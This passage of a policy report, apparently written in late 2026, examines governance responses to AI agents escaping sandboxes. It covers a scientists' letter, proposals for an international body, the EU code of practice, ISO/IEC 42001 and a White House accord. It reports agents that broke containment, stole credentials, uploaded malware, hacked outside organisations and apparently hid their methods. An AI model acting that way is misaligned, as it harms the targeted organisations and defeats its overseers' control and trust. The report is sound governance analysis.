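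Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the case. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The three critics would hold the company liable, and they think talk of AI "cheating" or making a "sacrifice" distracts from that and makes the technology sound more impressive. The panel had explained that it used such words as shorthand and did not mean to imply humanlike minds, but the critics reply that it did not follow its own warning when it wrote of agents "willingly" taking risks for the group.

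They are right about some of the language and about the danger that a company will blame its model. But the two readings are compatible, because OpenAI can be fully responsible for the attack, as California alleges in court, while its training also produces agents that hide their methods. Suing the company would give it a strong reason to fix that problem without telling anyone how. On liability, the brief also notes that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that the losses might be too large for one firm to pay.

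The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it could later correct, and Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs face less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny in exchange for speed seems reasonable for a document that makes no recommendations, provided the panel publishes corrections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a similar approach, with working groups releasing urgent reports as public drafts before the final versions were ready.

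### Evidence that neither group can see

Both groups depend on published work, and the most important evidence about frontier AI is often private. Carnegie's study found that the British-backed report had no way to use classified or proprietary data. Under the UN resolution, the panel is to synthesise existing research, but it has no right to demand documents or examine unreleased models. Climate scientists have an easier task in this respect because they can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission.

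Neither group can examine the internal model behind most of the July attack. Both can repeat METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but they can't check it against the evidence Anthropic redacted.

The panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could ask evaluators at METR or Apollo what they had seen, as far as their agreements allow. It could also ask developers for confidential briefings. This would help its members avoid mistakes, but a scientific assessment persuades people partly because they can trace its claims to their sources. If the panel cited confidential evidence, a sceptical government would have to take its 40 members at their word, and a company could influence the panel's conclusions by choosing what to show them.

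The panel's non-military limit excludes more evidence. Its July report left out autonomous weapons, along with malicious uses of chemistry and biology as far as they concern the military. The boundary will be hard to keep because a model that can break into a company's network can also break into an army's. Intelligence agencies also hold some of the best information about these abilities.

Giving the two groups more access would therefore help less than having the people who already have access publish more. If evaluators and national institutes could publish more of their findings, every government could read them, and the two groups could cite them without asking readers to take their word for it. Until then, a developer that redacts an evaluator's report also limits what international scientific assessments can include.

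## The scientists' letter of October 2026 and the case for an international body

On 13 October 2026, three weeks after the UN's scientific panel published its brief on AI agents, about 400 scientists signed an open letter with specific recommendations, which the panel is not allowed to make. They want developers to isolate AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and an international body to set common rules for containment and keep a record of failures.

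The signatories came from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) also names Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute. In BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), Toronto professor David Lie said he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and computer security.

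### What the scientists ask for

The letter followed a series of escapes. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a Meta model had hacked one. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* reports that the signatories consider these failures preventable and "irresponsible" by the normal standards of cybersecurity. They have four main demands:

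- **Isolation:** For now, organisations should keep cyber-capable models in strong sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. This includes "airgapping", or disconnecting them from the internet.
- **Independent oversight:** Someone outside the company should supervise these models, because voluntary commitments by the industry are not enough.
- **Shared standards:** An international body should standardise the best methods of containment and alignment. Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) adds that these methods should eventually allow models to leave isolation.
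- **A registry:** Organisations should report containment failures to the body, which would track them and in time make them public.

Technology firms have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that the malicious software they study cannot harm anyone else. But in August, Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI and security firms were considering connecting their tests to the internet to learn what models could do in the real world. Shortly before the letter appeared, Anthropic instead took all its internal evaluations offline because it couldn't guarantee that it could monitor and control its agents, according to Europa Press. So at least one leading developer thinks it can manage without internet access for a while, though its tests will probably be less realistic.

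### What the letter leaves open

The signatories do not specify which models count as cyber-capable. OpenAI's Astra models can break into a well-defended network, but they are also general-purpose products that customers use online, so complete isolation would take them off the market. The scientists probably mean isolation during development and testing, since they want models to be able to leave isolation later, but a binding standard would have to state this.

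Accounts also differ on what the registry would cover. Reuters describes a record of "significant" security incidents, while BetaKit reports that the scientists want organisations to report every containment failure. If the registry covered only significant incidents, OpenAI might have decided that the one in late May, when its staff saw an agent reaching the internet, was too minor to report.

The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers these escapes and lists the Chinese developer Moonshot among the companies involved. But the monitor relies on press articles, so it can only include what companies or journalists have already revealed. A registry with compulsory reporting could also include incidents that have not been made public.

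Containment rules would also have to cover outside evaluators, because these evaluators can cause the kind of accident they are supposed to help prevent. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its own incident on a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, which left three models with internet access. The models stole login credentials and uploaded malware.

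More importantly, the signatories do not specify who would set up the body, who would pay for it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had recently suggested a similar body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and include a way to report incidents. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which governments use to coordinate financial rules but which has no legal power to impose them.

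### Why national rules may not be enough

An AI agent can cause harm far from the people who run it. A San Francisco laboratory reported on 30 September that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI's agents had also accessed a United Nations website on a large scale. A country can punish an attack on its own systems, but it has little power over how a foreign laboratory runs its tests.

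In July, 1,178 people who work in AI, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a different open letter about AI systems that develop better AI. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, describes it as a call for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they wanted the option to exist. Zhang (2026), in *模型失控引发监管讨论升级*, reports that they wrote that every company and country faces great competitive pressure against slowing down alone. Their account is valuable because they work under this pressure and would have to live with the restrictions, although it also gives their employers an excuse for not slowing down.

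Strict rules in one country might also move dangerous work to another. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which companies relocate to avoid regulation. A frontier developer can't easily move all its staff and data centres, but it could more easily run one risky test in a rented data centre abroad. Or it might stay and lose customers to a foreign rival with looser rules.

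### An illustration of the race

The numbers in this example are invented to show how competition can lead careful companies to take risks. Two developers share a market worth 20. If both test their models carefully, each gets 10. If one skips the tests, it releases its model sooner and gets 14, leaving 6 for the other. If both skip the tests, each gets 10 again.

Skipping tests also makes accidents more likely. Each developer bears an expected accident cost of 3 for every developer that skips, including its rival. After subtracting these costs, the payoffs are as follows, with the first developer's payoff given first:

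| | Second developer tests | Second developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | 10 and 10 | 3 and 11 |
| First developer skips | 11 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

A developer gains 1 by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival skips. Both therefore skip and get 4 each, although they would each have got 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

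If every violation were caught, a penalty above 1 for skipping tests would make testing the better choice in both cases. If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the average penalty is a quarter of the official one, so the official penalty must exceed 4, which is 40% of what a careful developer would earn when both test. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty just above 2 would be enough. A body with good inspectors could therefore set lower penalties.

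Courts could achieve the same result by making developers pay for the harm they cause others. A developer that skips testing causes its rival a loss of 3. If it had to repay that loss, it would get 8 instead of 11 from skipping while its rival tests, less than the 10 it would get by testing. Testing would also be the better choice if the rival skipped. But the victim needs a court that can make a foreign company pay.

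Now suppose only the first developer's country penalises skipping tests. That developer tests, its foreign rival skips, and they get 3 and 11. Accidents become less likely, but the strict country's company is worse off than it was without any rules, when it got 4. Few governments would accept this for long. An agreement binding both countries would avoid the problem, provided each could check whether the other was enforcing it.

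The example probably exaggerates the temptation in some respects. Customers may avoid a careless developer, and lawsuits followed the Hugging Face break-in. Real developers also compete repeatedly. If each expected the other to answer a skipped test by skipping all later ones, a developer that skipped a test would expect to gain 1 once and then lose 6 in every later round. Even a rather impatient company would then test.

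This works only if each developer knows when the other has skipped its tests, so inspections and a registry would help even if the international body could not fine anyone. But a developer that expected one breakthrough to win the race outright would have little reason to worry about later rounds.

### What an international body could compel

Scientists and governments have proposed several kinds of body, and two existing agencies often serve as models. The table compares these agencies with three proposals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, issued the Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, in 2024. The red lines campaign began a year later. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.

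| Model or proposal | Who checks? | What could it compel? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | National regulators check companies, and an international agency audits the regulators | States must report where they depart from a standard. Only national regulators can give companies orders. |
| Nuclear energy | International inspectors | States that accept inspections must declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors. |
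| Venice statement | National safety authorities, with an international body eventually auditing their rules | National authorities could require developers to provide evidence of safety. The international body would mainly coordinate. |
| Red lines call | National regulators and an international verification body | Governments could license developers, order audits and punish violations of a treaty. |
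| World AI Cooperation Organization | No inspectors in the original proposal | The original proposal included no power over developers. |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has set standards for aircraft, crews and airports since the 1940s. It cannot ground a plane or fine an airline. Its standards matter because states can turn away aircraft from countries that do not meet them. For instance, if American officials find that a country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States.

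This arrangement would suit AI because governments could agree on a standard without giving up control of enforcement. It would need strong national regulators, and the heads of two AI companies have proposed similar regulators. Zhang reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an independent agency, similar to America's aviation regulator, that could block the release of a dangerous model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start by asking companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, and later make approval compulsory.

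But a ban on sales does little to control models that a company uses only internally. An aviation-style standard would have to make safe containment a condition of selling any model, including those that never escaped from a test. Foreign regulators would still have little power over a company that sold nothing abroad.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) send its own inspectors to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to make bombs. If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency also sets safety standards for power stations, but states generally don't have to follow them.

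Inspections can miss things. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea, which refused some inspections in the 1990s, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

AI inspectors would have an advantage in finding the largest data centres, because these need a great deal of electricity and many specialised chips. Telling whether a model inside one had escaped its sandbox would be much harder. Inspectors would need logs and some knowledge of the company's software, the kinds of access that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with their embedded evaluators. The nuclear treaty also lets the five states it recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would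 leave most frontier developers outside the system.

Under the Venice statement, national authorities would first agree to register models, report incidents, prepare for emergencies and set "tripwires", warning signs that call for action, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an international body that would bring these authorities together and eventually audit their regulations. In the long term, the scientists also wanted a body that could prevent the development of dangerous models, as Fortune (2024) reported. This gradual approach could start with the existing network of national institutes, but it would need institutes in many more countries, with legal powers that even the British institute lacks.

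The red lines campaign goes further, calling on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on bans with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggest possible bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on models that copy themselves without permission, but leave the final list to scientists and diplomats.

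By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The organisers' plan for that year was more modest than their headline demand, and a UN resolution or a group of ministers opening the way to negotiations would have been enough. Representatives of several governments attended the campaign's workshops, where the same six areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, came up repeatedly. Agreeing on these areas is easier than agreeing on the exact limits that models must not exceed.

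The campaign points out that states have negotiated treaties with their enemies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention created a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, a less encouraging example. That treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The two treaties suggest that verification matters at least as much as the text of a ban.

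China's proposal has a different emphasis. Premier Li Qiang presented the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and his government suggested the city as its headquarters. Its main aims were to coordinate national policies and help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. These aims could attract countries that feel excluded from the debate about frontier models. The United States would be unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai inspect American laboratories, and the original proposal did not include such inspections.

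The strictest design would go well beyond containment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while people keep using current, safe applications. This would address the possibility that no sandbox can hold a much more capable model. It would also require the greatest economic sacrifice, so each country would need much better evidence that the others were complying.

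### LeCun's objection and the limits of containment

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but did not sign the October letter. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling the recent incidents "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked, and he blames sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also thinks that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that talk of extinction only frightens the public. LeCun has started his own AI company, so he too has a commercial interest in how governments regulate the industry.

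LeCun and the signatories largely agree on what caused the incidents, since both blame poor security. If the incidents were ordinary engineering failures, a containment standard would be easier to write, because engineers already know many of the necessary precautions. Building codes and aviation rules exist largely to prevent ordinary engineering failures. LeCun's account is a good reason not to treat every escape as a sign of approaching catastrophe, but it doesn't show that companies will fix their sandboxes without outside pressure.

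Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who are generally sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but argue that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem and will need new research. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how companies organise their safety work. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

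The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will probably take years to achieve, while AI capabilities advance much faster. The timing is uncertain, but the British institute's December tests support this concern, since a standard that was adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed against its successors within months. An international body would need to revise its rules much faster than a treaty conference could, and to tell developers to stop a test if no available sandbox was good enough.

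### Europe, America and a global regulator

Shortly before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI. One practical argument for her view is that the Act is already law and includes penalties, while a new international body could take years to create. European rules may also influence companies outside Europe that want to sell there.

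But the Act cannot protect a Canadian library from a developer that does no business in Europe. It also applies less clearly to tests of unreleased models than to products on sale. An international standard could help the Commission enforce the Act by defining more exactly what counts as adequate containment, and the Commission could impose the penalties that an international body could not.

The American objection is more fundamental. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. American officials have since opposed even the UN's scientific panel and preferred the voluntary White House accord. They can fairly argue that a global regulator might be slow, answer to no electorate, and let rival governments obtain American secrets or hold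 back American companies.

These concerns count most against an inspectorate and much less against an aviation-style body, which would leave American officials in charge of American companies. The United States helped found both ICAO and the IAEA partly because common rules served its own interests. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A narrow agreement between the United States and China on containing cyber-capable models would cover most of the leading developers without creating a global regulator.

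Other countries could start without the United States and China. The 1997 treaty banning landmines shows that a coalition can adopt binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. But those powers kept their mines, and a containment treaty without the United States and China would likewise not cover most of the laboratories where models are likely to escape. Its members could still share incident reports and refuse to buy from companies that did not follow the standard.

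### Immature rules and large companies

An international body might turn today's best guesses into permanent rules. This risk is greater for alignment than for containment. Engineers have long experience disconnecting computers from networks, but nobody can reliably ensure that a highly capable model shares its developer's aims. The October letter calls for the body to standardise both. A developer could follow an official alignment procedure and be certified as safe when the science did not justify it.

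The body could reduce this danger by starting with containment and treating alignment mainly as a subject for research. It could also require results and let companies choose how to achieve them. For example, a standard might require an outside team to try to break out of a sandbox before a developer tests a model in it. Each rule could expire after a year unless the body renewed it, and the incident registry would help show which rules had failed.

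Detailed rules could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford secure data centres and compliance staff. Some of them already want common standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, after its models hacked outside systems, said the field needed "stronger, shared standards" for evaluation environments. The company may be right, but a standard that suited its existing systems could seriously burden a university laboratory. Governments could limit the rules to the most capable models and provide secure test facilities for smaller organisations to share.

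A strict isolation rule would effectively ban the release of cyber-capable open-weight models, because a developer can't keep a model offline once anyone can download it. That would remove some of the main competition to the large American companies and deprive defenders of tools like the one Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

OpenAI's public letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls for a worldwide effort to protect hospitals, water systems and other services, and argues that AI now gives defenders a chance to fix old weaknesses. This would help against attackers whom no containment rule could reach, including criminals with stolen or downloaded models. However, this approach leaves much of the work to potential victims, while the scientists' proposal puts more of the burden on the companies whose agents escape. A workable standard could give vetted defenders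 access to powerful models while requiring strict isolation for experiments in which nobody yet knows what the model will do.

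## Safety rules already in use: the EU code, technical standards and the White House accord

An international body for containment could take years to create, but developers already work under several sets of written rules. The European Union has a law on AI and a code that explains how to comply with it. Technical standards bodies have published general procedures for managing AI. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. These rules differ in how much they leave to the developer and in what happens to a developer that doesn't meet them.

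### The EU code, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the method, which the Act leaves largely open. Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the three groups that drafted the chapter. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models.

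Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta refused in July 2025. A company that stays out must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Signatories work through the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It then describes how each could come about.
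2. **Set acceptance criteria.** For each of the four, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards fail.
3. **Evaluate.** The developer tests the model, trying at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "critical".
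4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes on developing, selling or using the model.
5. **Report.** By the time the model goes on sale, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable.

A developer must complete the whole cycle before a model goes on sale. During development, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

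The second step gives developers the most freedom, because they set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The UN's scientific panel complained that nobody outside the company verifies such thresholds, but the code requires developers to justify them to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

The AI Office also receives the full report, while the public gets at most a summary. European officials could therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public work. The code lets developers redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws that bind them require it. The American government could use such a law to keep findings from European officials, much as it asked companies to keep models from the British government.

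### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to their own tests, signatories promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similar to a safe one.** Its benchmark scores must be no higher than those of a model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must have no reason to think it more dangerous.
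- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is sensible for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. It will seldom excuse a new frontier model, which usually outscores its predecessors. The second is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that offered them little time and imposed strict secrecy might find none willing to test its model, and could then release it without an outside test. It would have to explain this to the AI Office, but not until the model went on sale.

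Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. They do not say whether a fee from the developer creates financial dependence, or how large the fee would have to be. The European Commission said in a call for expert workshop participants that the AI Office was still developing its requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Meanwhile, the developer chooses its own evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the reform.

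The code is stronger on access and publication. It suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Once a model is on sale, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for testing the model or publishing results, if they follow certain rules. It also cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would increase the danger.

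This comes close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. But it covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so a student who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account is not protected.

### The Commission's powers and their first test

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, according to Lawfare. The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company that refuses a request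 for information can be punished for the refusal alone (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office has fewer people to use these powers than the British institute has for testing. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced plans to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and aims to have the expanded capacity running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then the office will depend heavily on developers' own documents and on evaluators it hires.

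By early September, the Commission had sent the first reported requests for information, to developers it did not name (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). Officials' questions to developers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

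On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on sale. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

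The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this limit may not help the Commission, even though an agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission may do better with the Act's preamble, which says developers should manage systemic risk over a model's whole life. The code explicitly includes development before a model goes on sale, and both companies signed it, but a voluntary code cannot widen the law. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model in the incidents that was already on sale in Europe.

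If the lawyers are right, the EU can do little about accidents with models that have never been on sale, even though some of the most serious risks arise at that stage. If the Commission is right, any developer that wants European customers, not just these two companies, will be accountable for how it runs its tests.

### How standards bodies write a standard

The code took about nine months to write, according to a statement by its chairs on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. The Commission could move this quickly because it appointed the chairs itself. A technical standard usually takes far longer because national committees have to agree on the text.

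At the international level, ISO and the IEC share a subcommittee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and the American National Standards Institute. When members approve a new project, they nominate experts to a working group, which writes the draft. Many of these experts work for technology companies, which can afford to lend staff for years of unpaid meetings. The national bodies then comment on the draft and cast one vote each. The final text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process typically takes about three years.

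Europe has two equivalent bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, which run a joint committee on AI. National bodies again nominate the experts and vote, but larger countries' votes count for more. Members must adopt an approved standard and withdraw any national one that conflicts with it. The Commission can also request a "harmonised" standard to support a law. Once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Signing the code does not give a company this presumption.

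The standards meant to support the AI Act are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed on shortcuts, such as letting some drafts skip the final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the legal requirements that depend on the standards, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

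Frontier developers will gain little even if the committee meets its new target, because the request concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, not the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. The Act lets frontier developers rely on the code until a harmonised standard for their models exists, so they may need the code for years.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

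The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

Separate certification bodies, not ISO itself, examine a company's management system and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The company chooses and pays its certifier, although national accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers.

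An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, but not that any particular model is safe or that a sandbox will contain it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and its models broke into three organisations during later tests. The certificate was not false, since nobody had certified the test environment as escape-proof. Ziosi and colleagues also list 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI systems. A hospital buying an AI product may reasonably prefer a certified supplier, but a government deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release would learn very little from the certificate.

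### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting in early December with the administration's AI task force, each company accepted the following deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

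- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Other American law may still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive customers about their practices, but a suit over the accord would require a public promise specific enough to break.

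Oddly, each company's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before its deadline for adopting the standards the auditor would presumably check. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones, and an auditor might confirm that a company had fully followed a weak standard. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord's advantages are speed and reach. If the companies meet its deadlines, they will produce written controls within four months of signing, a small fraction of the time ISO would need. The accord also includes Meta, which rejected the European code. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If that happens, the standards the companies write for themselves in January could become the starting point for binding rules, and who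 had checked them would matter a great deal.

### One test under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network. The table compares what the three instruments require of the developer.

| | EU code | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do before the test? | Assess the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, go ahead only if it finds them acceptable, and keep the model in a sandbox or use an equally effective alternative | Follow its own procedures for assessing and controlling risk | Nothing specific for now. From 31 January 2027 it should have its own minimum standards for safety controls |
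| Must the model be offline? | No | No | Only if the company's own standards require it |
| Must an outsider approve the test? | No | No | No |
| What if the developer breaks the rules? | The Commission can investigate and fine it under the Act, if the Act covers such tests | It may lose its certificate | It faces no formal penalty |

The European code is the most demanding, but it might not have prevented the July break-in. It calls for sandboxes mainly to stop a model from stealing its own weights, not from attacking other companies, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox anyway. The code also calls for attempts to break a developer's security measures only "as appropriate", so a developer could decide that its sandbox needed little testing.

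The code also requires signatories to review their safety procedures after an incident or near miss that suggests their risks are unacceptable, which might have helped more. OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. A review then could have exposed the problem six weeks before the attack, but only if someone had recognised the event as a near miss.

The EU code, the technical standards and the White House accord do not require isolation from the internet or supervision by someone outside the company, both of which the scientists asked for in October. The Illinois audit law does not require approval before each test.

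### Why AI risk is hard to standardise

In May 2026 scientists, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The result was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They concluded that AI's abilities and use are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure and manage the risks. Staff of both Chinese and American developers agreed on this, though they took part as individuals.

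A standard that sets a limit needs a measurement that different teams can repeat, as Gujarat's inspectors could. Measurements of AI depend far more on the tester's choices. In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. One team measures the chance that it succeeds in a single attempt, which is 5%. Another measures the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent attempts, which is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer's danger tier begins at 50%, the first team will place the model below it and the second above it, though both worked correctly.

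A standard could settle this by fixing the number of attempts at 20. The two teams' results would then be comparable, but they might still be misleading, because a real attacker could try a thousand times or give the model better tools. The industry's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for capability tests can make assessors' work inconsistent.

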